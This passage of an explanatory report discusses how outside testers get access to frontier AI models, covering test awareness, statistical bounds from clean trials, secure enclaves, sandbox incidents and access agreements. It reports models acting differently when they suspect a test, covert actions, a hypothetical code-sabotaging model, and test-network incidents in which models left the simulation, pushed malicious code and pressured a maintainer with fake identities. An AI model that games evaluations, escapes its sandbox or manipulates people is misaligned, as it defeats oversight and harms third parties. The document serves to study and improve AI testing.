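For a closed model, that estimate may be too cautious. Customers who cannot fine-tune the model cannot repeat the tester's attack, and they may never find a prompt that works as well. Tampering results improved predictions of the worst prompt attack only modestly, raising the correlation from 0.77 to 0.83. All 65 models were also derived from one small model, so larger models could behave differently. The experiment supports deep access most strongly when someone could obtain the model's weights or fine-tune it through a service.

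A newer argument for deeper access concerns models that notice when they are being tested. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with the auditing institute AVERI, describes an experiment on OpenAI's o3. When Apollo and OpenAI removed passages of reasoning in which o3 speculated that it was being tested, its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. The two edits moved the rate in opposite directions, which suggests that o3's belief about being tested affected its behaviour and that the changes were not just a side effect of editing its reasoning.

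Reading a model's reasoning does not always reveal whether it suspects a test. When Anthropic examined the activations of its Claude Mythos Preview, it found signs of unspoken test awareness in 6.5% of cases. The model mentioned its suspicion in only 0.8%. The methods for reading activations are new, and the true rate of unspoken awareness could be higher or lower than 6.5%.

Apollo asks for raw chains of thought, fine-tuning, versions with fewer safeguards, and activations, and wants the EU to treat this access as the "state of the art" for testing whether people could lose control of a model. This is stricter than AL2, which doesn't include activations. Apollo also asks that developers with tools for suppressing a model's test awareness give testers equivalent ones. Apollo would use this access, so it is hardly neutral, but the o3 result is hard to dismiss. A clean black-box result is weak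 evidence of a model's honesty if the model could have known it was being tested.

### The case for less access

Many tests don't need more than API access. In 2023, Benjamin Bucknall and Robert Trager reviewed 66 AI safety papers and interviewed 12 researchers for *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*. Five of the 15 papers that measured what models can do or how safely they behave used only an API, compared with none of the 25 on interpretability, the study of how models work internally. Interviewees thought they could still learn plenty from outputs, as long as they could automate their prompts and afford to send enough of them.

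Eight of the 12 researchers interviewed complained that APIs gave them too little information about the model. One had published a paper that explained a model's behaviour by assuming the developer had fine-tuned it on human feedback, and later learned that it hadn't. Bucknall and Trager recommend a research API through which researchers could see which model they were using, how the developer trained it and its output scores. They could also fine-tune the model, use old versions and compare related models of different sizes. None of this requires giving testers the weights, although interpretability research would need more access. The sample is small, and the interviews took place before test awareness became a common worry. Some of the researchers already expected that outputs would not be enough for more capable models.

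Testers have found serious flaws using only a model's outputs. Amazon's researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards with prompts, and Carlini and colleagues needed only an API account to work out the width of OpenAI's models. Developers take such findings seriously because an attacker could do the same, whereas a flaw that appears only after a tester has altered the weights may never affect a customer.

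Deeper access also means more work for the company. Staff have to set up restricted accounts, supervise the testers and answer their questions, and those with the right experience may be too busy. The company also has to guard against misuse of any helpful-only model it provides. Charnock and colleagues think the benefits may outweigh these burdens, partly because companies already volunteer for outside assessments that no law requires. That is weak evidence, because a company that volunteers for an easy, shallow test has not shown that a deep one is worth the effort. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, sees outside assessment as most valuable when a model approaches a dangerous level of ability or relies on a new kind of safeguard. Concentrating effort on those cases seems sensible.

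One weakness of the rule of least access is that it assumes testers know in advance what they will need. Strange results often raise questions that nobody planned for. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, instead calls for the access that senior employees have when they do comparable risk assessments, with exceptions for customers' data and other people's sensitive information.

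As a compromise, Apollo suggests that outside testers should get access equivalent to what the developer's own staff used to answer the same question, unless the developer can show that the testers don't need it. This doesn't help when the developer's staff never asked the question.

### What a clean result rules out

Suppose a tester runs *n* trials and sees no failures. If the model fails each trial independently with probability *p*, the chance of *n* clean trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. If the true rate were any higher, fewer than one in 20 such sets of trials would be clean. Since ln 0.05 ≈ −3 and ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p* when *p* is small, −*np* ≈ −3, and the bound is about 3/*n*.

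After 3,000 trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.1%, which would mean 10,000 failures in 10 million uses. To lower that bound to ten failures in 10 million uses, the tester would need three million trials without a failure.

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes tests that put the model in invented situations where it could, for example, blackmail someone to avoid being shut down. With extended thinking on, which lets the model reason before it answers, it took no deceptive actions in about 26,000 prompts. The formula gives an upper bound of about 0.012%, or roughly 1,150 in 10 million such situations. With extended thinking off, the model took two deceptive actions in another 26,000 or so prompts. For two failures, the 3 in the formula becomes 6.3, which raises the bound to about 0.024%.

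Even these bounds are probably too optimistic. Anthropic wrote the scenarios by hand, so many of the prompts must have been similar, and variants of one prompt are not independent trials. The model was also much more likely than its predecessors to consider that it might be in a test.

The formula does not work when someone is looking for failures. Ordinary users run into a failure by chance, at about the rate the tester estimated. An attacker searches for a prompt that works, then uses it every time and may post it online. A failure that affects one ordinary request in a million could affect nearly every request from people who have read the post. When testers want to rule out attacks, the number of trials matters less than how many skilled people tried to find one, for how long, and with what access.

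The model itself can also be the adversary. Anthropic gives the example of a model that inserts a security hole into the code it writes about once per million requests. A test of 26,000 requests would have less than a 3% chance of catching it, yet 10 million users' requests would produce about ten such holes. A model that recognised tests could avoid being caught even in a much larger one. Kovarik and colleagues argue in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) that tests reveal little about behaviour after release unless their designers allow for models that understand their situation and reason strategically. They recommend analysing a test as a game between the tester and the model.

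### How long a test takes

The Code treats 20 business days as appropriate for most tests, but in practice testers have had much less time. Apollo and AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its 2025 release, according to Charnock and colleagues.

In a week, testers can run public benchmarks and known attacks, which will find obvious flaws. They usually don't have time to design a test for the new model, fix the test when it breaks, or repeat it. Sonnet 4.5 needed a test designed for it. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* quotes Anthropic's finding that the model "would generally behave unusually well" after it recognised a test. Apollo could not rule out that the model's low rates of deception were "at least partially driven by its evaluation awareness", as Dataconomy's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 flags its own AI safety tests* (2025) reports. To find out,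 Apollo would have needed more time and deeper access to run an experiment like the one on o3.

Longer tests can delay a release and tie up the developer's staff. The developer may also keep changing the model during the test and release a version the testers did not examine. Even a long test can miss the risk if it is badly timed. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a model can do harm inside the company long before its release. AISI suggests testing again whenever a model passes the previous best during training, when it gains a new tool such as web search, or when outside research makes it easier to get more out of the model.

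Some testers now get access for much longer. Apollo Research announced on 16 November, in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), that six of its staff would work inside OpenAI for four months, examining models during training, testing and internal use. OpenAI also signed agreements with METR, Goodfire and the research organisation Transluce. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes OpenAI's list of what assessors may receive, depending on the assessment: checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with staff. He welcomes the programme but says it falls short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

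By early December, Apollo and OpenAI disagreed about how much the pilot covered. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said that OpenAI had interpreted the pilot's full scope as "one part of one model's training" (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*). OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. If Meinke is right, Apollo will not be able to check in four months whether OpenAI's models have worked against the company during internal use, because Apollo cannot see the evidence.

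The times in the table below are rough estimates based on the Code's 20-day figure and the length of Apollo's pilot.

| Question | Model access | Information | Time | What a clean result supports |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Can a customer get past the safeguards? | Outputs, with the filters on | System prompt and list of safeguards | A week for known attacks, 20 business days for new ones | These testers found no way through |
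| How often does the model fail in ordinary use? | Automated prompts to a fixed version; log probabilities help | How customers use the model | Days, once the test exists | A failure rate below about 3/*n* in similar use |
| Can the model do something dangerous? | Helpful-only version, filters off, fine-tuning | Relevant training topics, tools, developer's own results | At least 20 business days | These methods did not bring the ability out |
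| Has the developer removed dangerous knowledge? | Fine-tuning, and activations if possible | What the developer removed, and how | At least 20 business days | These attempts did not recover it |
| Does the model behave better because it suspects a test? | Raw chains of thought that testers can edit, activations | Developer's own findings on test awareness | More than 20 business days | No sign that suspicion changed the behaviour tested |
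| Has the model worked against its developer? | Checkpoints; possibly none for a review of logs | Training data, monitoring records, interviews with staff | Months inside the company | No sign of it in the records that testers saw |

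## Giving deep access without handing over the model

A tester can use a model's activations and gradients without holding its weights. The model can run on a machine that the developer controls, or on one that neither side can open alone, and the tester receives only the numbers she needs. Weights that are handed over can leak. In February 2023, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full weights soon appeared on BitTorrent, a public file-sharing network. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a study that Google supported, counts this as an accidental exposure.

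The table lists four alternatives, starting with the one that depends most on trusting the developer.

| Arrangement | What keeps the weights secret | Can the developer see the test? | Maturity in late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Research interface | The developer's own server | Yes | Working tools for open-weight models |
| Secured room | Locked-down computers and supervision | Usually | A first pilot of testers working inside OpenAI |
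| Secure enclave | Encryption built into the chip | No, if the chip and software hold | Several pilots, one with a commercial closed model |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Mathematics | Yes | Research, too slow for large models |

### A research interface

A research interface is an API with extra functions for testers. A tester sends a prompt and names the layers she wants to inspect. The developer's server runs the model and sends back the activations from those layers, but the weights always stay on the server. The tester can also ask the server to change the activations, for example by adding numbers that strengthen or weaken the model's internal representation of being tested, and see how the answer changes.

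*vLLM-Lens*, an open-source tool from AISI, already adds such functions to the serving program vLLM. One evaluation of Kimi-K2.5, an open-weight model with a trillion weights, took under five minutes on four machines. The tool reaches only the residual stream, the running list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to, so a tester who wants to study the steps inside a layer needs another tool.

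However, activations can reveal a model's weights. Much of a model's computation is multiplying a list of numbers *x* by a matrix of weights *W* to get a new list, *y* = *Wx*. Each pair of *x* and *y* gives a tester one equation for each row of *W*. If *x* has *d* entries, *d* independent examples are enough to solve for the whole matrix. If *d* is 8,192, the tester would need the activations for about 8,192 tokens, the length of a long magazine article.

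The residual stream is safer to share, because several matrices and non-linear steps lie between one reading and the next, which makes it harder to solve for each matrix separately. With enough readings, a rival could still train an imitation of a layer. A cautious developer would instead return a summary, such as a single score for how strongly the activations suggest that the model has identified its input as a likely test.

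Hurel and colleagues rate permission to change a model's internals as the riskiest kind of access, since a dishonest tester could remove safeguards or plant a backdoor. Much of that danger goes away if the tester edits a temporary copy that the developer deletes after the test. Deleting the edited copy does not reduce the separate risk that someone copies the weights.

The tester has to trust the developer too, because she cannot see which model the server is running. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Position*, suggest giving each version a unique identifier that reveals nothing about the model. This would prevent accidental mix-ups, but the developer assigns the identifiers, so it could still deliberately submit one version for testing and sell another.

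### A secured room

Alternatively, the tester can work at the developer's premises. She leaves her phone and laptop outside and uses a company computer that has no internet access and accepts no storage devices. She can use the same tools as the developer's researchers, including gradients and fine-tuning, and can ask the people who built the model what a strange result means. Someone from the company checks her notes and results before she takes them away. US patent cases often use a similar arrangement for secret source code, in which the other side's expert reads the code on an offline computer and may print only a limited number of pages.

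Hurel and colleagues recommend environments that block exports, logs of each session, security screening for testers, and credentials that expire automatically. Expiry matters because an account left open after a test gives attackers an unmonitored way in.

Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, preferred on-site testing but considered it unfeasible at the time. Apollo's four-month pilot inside OpenAI suggests that it is now feasible for at least one large developer, although Apollo and OpenAI still disagree about what the pilot covers. The main burden is staff time, since a small testing organisation may not be able to spare people for months and the developer has to supervise whoever comes.

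A locked room stops files from leaving, but a tester who has read the training code will remember the idea behind it, and only a contract can restrict what she does with that knowledge. The room also doesn't keep her questions private from the developer, which owns the computer she types them on.

### When the test is secret too

Testers also need to keep their questions secret. If a developer sees them, they may end up in the training data of its next model, even by accident, and inflate that model's test scores. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found strong evidence of such leaks in about half of 31 models.

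A developer could also train on the questions on purpose. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) warns that a developer could teach a model to hide its abilities on specific tasks. Some questions are dangerous in themselves. A good test of whether a model can help with a biological weapon has to include specific details about weapons, so a government institute may not be free to show it to a company.

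Bucknall and colleagues call this the mutual privacy problem and define it with sets. Let *P*<sub>M</sub> be what the model's owner wants to keep private and *R*<sub>E</sub> what the evaluator needs to know about the owner's side. If the two sets overlap, there is a privacy problem. The evaluator likewise has private information *P*<sub>E</sub>, and the owner has needs *R*<sub>M</sub>. The problem is mutual when both overlaps contain something:

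*P*<sub>M</sub> ∩ *R*<sub>E</sub> ≠ ∅ and *P*<sub>E</sub> ∩ *R*<sub>M</sub> ≠ ∅

A government institute may need a helpful-only model that the developer would rather not share. The developer may want to read the institute's questions to make sure the test is fair, but the institute would rather not show them.

Testers have mostly protected their most sensitive test material by withholding it. When they ran the ARC-AGI reasoning test on OpenAI's o3 through OpenAI's own service, they used only the "semi-private" questions, because running the fully held-out set there would have exposed it to OpenAI.

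When the tester keeps the questions secret, the developer cannot spot faulty ones, and it cannot easily repair a flaw in its model without an example of that flaw. The tester can hand over the prompts that caused failures after the test, but then has to write new ones for the next test.

### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave can hide the model from the tester and the test from the developer at the same time. The chip encrypts everything in the enclave's memory with a key that it creates when the enclave starts and destroys when it stops, so the owner of the computer sees only scrambled data. A test of the kind that Trask and colleagues describe goes roughly like this:

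1. One party starts an enclave, usually on a rented cloud machine, with software that both sides have agreed on.
2. The chip computes a hash of the software, which is a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the software changes. It signs the hash with a secret key built in at the factory.
3. Each party checks the signature and compares the hash with the one it expected. Engineers call this remote attestation.
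4. If the hashes match, the developer sends its encrypted weights and the tester sends her encrypted questions.
5. Both parties review and approve the code that will use them.
6. The enclave runs the test, releases the agreed results and shuts down.

A hash shows which software is running only if people can connect it to source code they have read. The enclave's builders therefore have to publish the source in a form that anyone can rebuild into the same file, with the same hash. One honest person who rebuilds it and gets a different hash is enough to expose a substitution.

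Step 5 is awkward because the code may also contain secrets. Trask and colleagues would let each side hide parts of its code, as long as software in the enclave confirms that the hidden parts call only approved functions, none of which can send data out. The tester then knows that the hidden code only does arithmetic, without learning what it calculates.

The method still depends on the chip. If the manufacturer's keys leaked, an attacker could pass off an ordinary computer as an enclave. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, mentioned several known attacks on enclaves, including side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from signs such as timing, and memory aliasing, which makes two addresses point to the same piece of memory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rated enclaves for evaluation as one to four years away. It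 said that it was unclear how well current designs would withstand attack and that new chips might be necessary.

Whoever houses the enclave is best placed to attack it. Because a tester can write new questions after a leak but a developer can't undo a leak of its weights, it makes sense to keep the enclave with the developer or a neutral host, even though this puts the tester's questions at more risk.

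Hiding the questions from the developer also makes misuse harder to detect, because the developer cannot tell whether someone with a helpful-only model is measuring its knowledge of pathogens or using that knowledge. The best protection is to release only overall scores, which are no use to a person who wants instructions, but this does not work when the tester needs to read the answers.

### Enclave pilots

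In 2024, AISI, Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined used an enclave to run a biology test on GPT-2, an old OpenAI model. Both the model and the questions were public. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) reports that the evaluation took under two hours after setup. But according to Trask and colleagues, the test used only five rows of data. The trial therefore showed that two organisations could jointly approve a computation, but gave little evidence about speed.

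Schnabl and colleagues built a fuller prototype the following year. It ran Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks covering general knowledge, summarising and toxic language. The enclave then published a signed record linking the score to hashes of the model, the test code and the questions. When a customer uses the model in another enclave, that enclave checks the model's hash against the record and runs the model only if they match. This prevents a developer from testing one version and selling another to customers who insist on the check.

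The prototype was very slow because Amazon's enclaves ran only on ordinary processors, not on GPUs, the chips on which large models normally run.

| | Enclave, ordinary processor | No enclave, ordinary processor | No enclave, GPU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Accuracy on general knowledge | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

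The test cost about 48 times as much in the enclave as on a GPU. Using an ordinary processor instead of a GPU made it 21.7 times as expensive, which is the figure in the paper's introduction, and the enclave then a little more than doubled that cost. Accuracy also fell, mainly because the team had to compress the model to fit it into the enclave's memory.

If each answer were 500 tokens long, a test with 26,000 prompts, like Anthropic's deception test of Claude Sonnet 4.5, would take about 82 days in this enclave and 18 hours on the GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expected GPUs with built-in enclaves to reduce the overhead to around five times.

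Google ran its pilot on such a GPU. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced on August 27 that outsiders had tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller and older closed models, with secret questions. The auditing institute AVERI used AILuminate benchmark prompts that no model had ever processed. The prompts covered weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. Singapore's AI safety institute tested for content that would be harmful in Singapore. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* says that neither tester could see the weights and that Google could see neither the prompts nor the responses.

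The pilot was the first to put a company's secret weights and another organisation's secret questions in the same enclave. The testers saw only the model's answers, so the pilot protected their questions but did not give them deeper access to the model.

It also relied on trust more than the design requires. Rewriting Google's code so that the testers could inspect or check all of it would have taken too much engineering, so some of it stayed hidden, and AVERI accepted this. Outsiders could not fully rebuild the enclave's operating system, because each build takes a private signing key as an input. Google, already the developer and cloud host, also signed and verified the attestation through its own services.

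That arrangement is still much stronger than sending secret questions to Google's ordinary API. But Isaac and colleagues overstate this when they write that double-blind evaluations "eliminate" the compromise between exposing the weights and exposing the test, because a tester who distrusted Google would want another company to run the machine and confirm what was on it.

Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead at less than 5%, but that figure comes from a 2023 NVIDIA article, not their pilot. They found that the bottleneck was legal agreements and code review. The pilot used a single GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory, but the largest models need many GPUs with encrypted links between them.

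### A research interface inside an enclave

*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, combines an enclave with a research interface. It calls the result "de facto glass-box" access, meaning that the tester can learn nearly as much as if she could see everything. The design has three parts:

- Confidential computing, the general name for running software in enclaves, keeps the weights encrypted in use and proves which software is running.
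- A standard "Evaluation Instrumentation Interface" lets the tester request signals from inside the model without seeing the raw weights.
- A controlled exit checks and limits everything that leaves, so that the tester cannot slowly copy the model.

A standard interface would let a tester write an experiment once and run it on several companies' models, and would spare each developer from negotiating every request from scratch. The paper describes three ways to deploy the system, which differ in whom the tester and the developer have to trust. According to the paper, the enclaves are ready for production, while the interface is a concrete design that someone still has to build and test. That assessment of the enclaves is fair for ordinary business data but less convincing for weights that a foreign intelligence service might want, given the known attacks on enclaves.

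Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, has tested an architecture of this kind. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) describe the trial in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, written on behalf of Tinfoil, which supplied the enclaves. The architecture lets testers copy activations, steer the model by changing them, compute gradients with respect to the input, and see which of the model's specialised sub-networks handle each token. The trial ran AISI's vLLM-Lens on GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion weights, across eight GPUs. Because GLM-5.1 is an open-weight model, the trial measured speed but not whether a developer would trust the arrangement with a secret.

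With ordinary serving, the enclave slowed GLM-5.1 by 6.7%. With the activations exposed, it slowed the model by 33.4%. McCann-Sayles and Verma traced the difference using timings from another model:

| Set-up | Without enclave | With enclave | Slowdown from the enclave |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary serving | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11.1% |
| Step-by-step mode, activations not copied | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33.1% |
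| Step-by-step mode, activations copied | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38.3% |

An enclave encrypts the traffic between the computer's main processor and its GPU. Normally, vLLM records all the GPU's instructions for producing a token and replays them with one command, so there is little traffic to encrypt. But a replay skips the code that copies the activations, so vLLM has to issue hundreds of instructions one at a time to read them, and the encryption slows each exchange.

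The full slowdown for a developer is larger than 38%, because step-by-step mode takes more than three times as long as ordinary serving even without an enclave. Going from ordinary serving to an enclave with readable activations raises the time from 0.445 to 2.168 seconds, a nearly fivefold increase. That would be too slow for a public chatbot but acceptable for many tests. McCann-Sayles and Verma expect to recover some of the speed by using step-by-step mode only for the layers that the tester wants to read.

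### What an output limit protects

Suppose a model has a trillion weights and each takes one byte. The whole model is then 10¹² bytes, or one terabyte. If the enclave lets out at most 100 megabytes a day, which is 10⁸ bytes, copying the weights takes

10¹² ÷ 10⁸ = 10,000 days, or about 27 years.

A thief who used the entire allowance every day of a four-month test would get a little over 1% of the model. The limit has to cover all the testers together, because a thief with 100 accounts, each allowed 100 megabytes a day, could copy the whole model in 100 days. Compressing the weights to half a byte each would halve that time but make the copy slightly worse.

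Limiting how much data the tester can take out does not protect small secrets. A model's width is a single number, such as 8,192, that fits in two bytes. A complete description of the architecture might fit in a few kilobytes, which the tester could take out in the first second. To protect the architecture, the developer also has to control which signals the tester can request.

Raw chains of thought fall in between. If each transcript takes ten kilobytes, a day's allowance holds 10,000, about the number of examples the Shanghai team used to distil o1. A developer worried about distillation would need a separate, much lower limit for reasoning text, or could require testers to read it inside the enclave.

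The limit also restricts honest testers. At two bytes per number, the activations of one layer with a width of 8,192 take up about 16 kilobytes per token, so the daily allowance would cover about 6,100 tokens, or perhaps a dozen pages of text. Testers would have to do most of their analysis inside the enclave and export only the results, so the developer would have to provide computing power and software there. If someone has to approve each export, a tester following up an unexpected result may spend much of her time waiting.

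### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof would remove the need to trust a chip. The developer first publishes a cryptographic commitment, which ties it to one set of weights. The tester then sends questions, and the developer returns the model's answers with a proof that the committed weights produced them. She can check the proof without seeing the weights. If the developer attached the same kind of proof to the answers it sells, customers could confirm that they were using the model she tested.

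The idea works because checking a result takes much less computation than producing it. Suppose a developer says that multiplying two large matrices *A* and *B* gives *C*. The tester picks a random list *r* of zeros and ones, then compares *A*(*Br*) with *Cr*. This takes far less work than multiplying *A* by *B*, and a wrong *C* passes at most half the time. After 20 rounds, each with a new random list, a wrong *C* has less than a one-in-a-million chance of passing every round. The tester sees all three matrices in this example, but zero-knowledge proofs use related checks on disguised versions of the numbers.

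Producing the proof is the slow part. Schnabl and colleagues say a system that proves a model's answers this way is orders of magnitude slower than their own approach, which was about 100 times slower than a GPU. For now, proofs are too slow for long tests of large models, although they may suit something small, such as a safety classifier.

In most schemes, the developer also would not be able to hide the model's architecture from the checker, because the proof follows the model's calculations step by step. The developer has to see the tester's questions to answer them. The proof shows only that the developer did the arithmetic correctly on the committed weights, so it cannot make up for a poor choice of questions.

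Secure multi-party computation, a cryptographic method for computing a joint result from secret inputs, could hide both the questions and the weights. *Auditor in a box* points out that its overhead can be prohibitive and instead proposes putting a trusted language model in a sealed box, letting it read both sides' secrets, and releasing only its verdict. This could work for simple questions about documents. But it brings back the need to trust the box, and a dishonest party could hide instructions in its files, just as the job candidate hid them in a CV.

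None of these methods is in routine use for testing closed models. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a gap between the secure auditing infrastructure that is possible and what is in place.

### Securing the tester's own environment

A tester's computers can also put outsiders at risk, particularly when the test involves hacking and the developer has switched off the model's safeguards. OpenAI (2026) disclosed two such cases on August 4 in *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models*.

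The first happened at AISI, which was testing seven models on simulated computer networks. AISI had given the models internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), models acted outside the simulation in 10 of 122 runs, taking 19 unsanctioned actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused.

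AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on July 28, three days after the behaviour began, and stopped the tests within about an hour. AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm. The models already had internet access and did not break out of their test machines. Nobody had told them what they could and couldn't do with that access, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions made the task look impossible by legitimate means. The mistake doesn't fully explain the behaviour, which also occurred in runs with correct instructions.

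The second case happened at Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking skills. It told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. The name of a fictional target happened to match a real website, and an OpenAI model broke into that site, apparently taking it for part of the exercise. Martin (2026) reports in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* that the same fault affected tests of models from Anthropic and Meta. Irregular declined to say whether it had affected other clients.

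AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests and introduced tighter control of internet access, live monitoring of each test, and a review of how it designs tests. It could resume most of its testing by October 1, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). OpenAI promised to review its rules for outside tests, including when to allow internet access, how to handle credentials, and when to stop.

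Governments then published voluntary guidance. In October, NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) advised testers to give a model only the access its task requires. ("Super intelligence" is the US government's current term for AI.) The guidance also advised testers, where possible, to let the model reach only approved network addresses through a monitored gateway, and to discard test machines after one use. A fresh machine is not enough if the network stays open. Some models in AISI's tests had found and used accounts and files that an earlier model left online.

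NIST, NSA and CISA also tell testers to watch for channels through which a model could copy its own weights, and to expect the model to find any configuration error. Australia's *Securing AI testing environments*, published in November, recommends short-lived credentials and rehearsed emergency shutdowns. It warns against relying only on prompts or the model's built-in safeguards. Irregular's models had been told in a prompt that they were offline.

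The controlled exit that stops a tester from copying a model would also stop the model from reaching third parties' websites. For many hacking tests, the tester can copy the necessary tools into the sealed environment beforehand and leave the internet disconnected. This makes the test somewhat less realistic, because a real attacker can look things up and improvise. A low score may therefore underestimate what the model could do outside the sealed environment.

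## Agreeing on secrecy, redaction and publication

Technical controls can stop a tester from taking the model's weights, but they don't determine what she may tell the public. The developer and the tester settle that in an access agreement, a contract that also sets what she may examine and whom she may talk to. If the agreement lets the developer delete a finding, the months of work behind it help nobody outside the company. OpenAI's pilots of November 2026 are a useful case because two of the four testing organisations, Apollo Research and Transluce, published the main terms of their agreements.

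### From September's pledges to November's pilots

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI promised "editorial independence", according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026). Sam Altman also promised evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems, after details emerged of an attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's own autonomous AI systems, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo Research argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught that incident, because it arose much earlier in development.

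On September 22, OpenAI set out four areas of work and seven principles for outside testing, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). The first area is the safety case, a structured argument that the company is managing an activity's risks adequately. Testers would check whether the evidence is sound, whether staff kept to the safety case's conditions, and whether training rewards deception. OpenAI wrote that access should let testers "reach their own conclusions". The same principles give developers time to fix problems before publication and let them request redactions.

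A tester's independence under those conditions depends on who decides when the two sides disagree. On October 13, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Its sources, two unnamed people familiar with the talks, said the companies feared for their trade secrets and worried that embedded testers would take proprietary information to rivals.

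OpenAI's earlier contracts were stricter in most respects. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts that required testers to get written approval before publishing research. Confidential information included anything testers produced using an unreleased model, and even the terms of the contract. A tester could therefore have broken the contract by saying that OpenAI had refused them some access. In one excerpt, the duty of confidentiality lasted two years, which is a long time in this field, but for trade secrets it lasted as long as they remained secret.

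The November terms give testers more freedom. Transluce has editorial control over its report, and both Transluce and Apollo may describe the limits on their work. The table is based on the testers' announcements and on OpenAI's descriptions of the pilots, which Mowshowitz quotes.

| | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scope | Whether models covertly work against their developer and whether safeguards would detect it; six people for four months | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run to date | How well OpenAI's own tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks; six weeks | Monitoring and debugging of training runs |
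| Access | In the first stage, selected models and checkpoints, training data, test results, monitoring systems and researchers | Checkpoints, transcripts from training and tests, and monitoring records for that run | A handful of models, raw chains of thought, selected tests, past transcripts and safety-case documents | Models' internal workings, which it analyses with its own software |
| Results | Two public reports | An assessment of the run, with a preliminary agreement to assess OpenAI's monitors as well | A public report on released models, and a complete version for a board committee | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some published |

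None of this amounts to what Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that the organisation's access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where employees discuss their work. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. According to Mowshowitz, the company presents the pilots as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord, without mentioning Altman's pledge.

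Anthropic has said it will set up a similar programme. In November, METR published a report on how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's model development. According to NPR, the report prompted concern in the field about AI that builds more powerful AI. METR was evidently able to publish a finding that was awkward for Anthropic, though only their contract would show what Anthropic had the right to remove.

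### How much the test covers and how it can grow

A developer wants a fixed scope because each extra model or dataset takes staff time to prepare and could leak. But the developer also chooses the material, so it can steer the tester away from a problem by offering other models and transcripts, without refusing her anything.

OpenAI's arrangement with METR deals with part of this. They agreed on one training run, within which METR sets its own priorities and can change its searches and experiments as it learns more. A developer could abuse such an arrangement by offering a minor run in which little could go wrong. This is less of a worry here because OpenAI offered its largest run, but METR's results will not cover the other runs.

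Transluce can ask for more access during its six weeks, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will then report publicly what it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. This reporting would embarrass OpenAI only if it refused a request without good reason. To be useful, the list of requests has to remain in the report after redaction. The two sides could agree beforehand that each entry will give the type of material, the date, the decision and the reason, in words that do not identify an unreleased product.

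Slow answers can do as much damage as refusals. Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks, or 30 working days, and begins in early December, so it includes the Christmas holidays. A request that takes ten working days to answer would use up at least a third of the pilot. A deadline of two or three days, after which the tester may record an unanswered request as refused, would prevent this.

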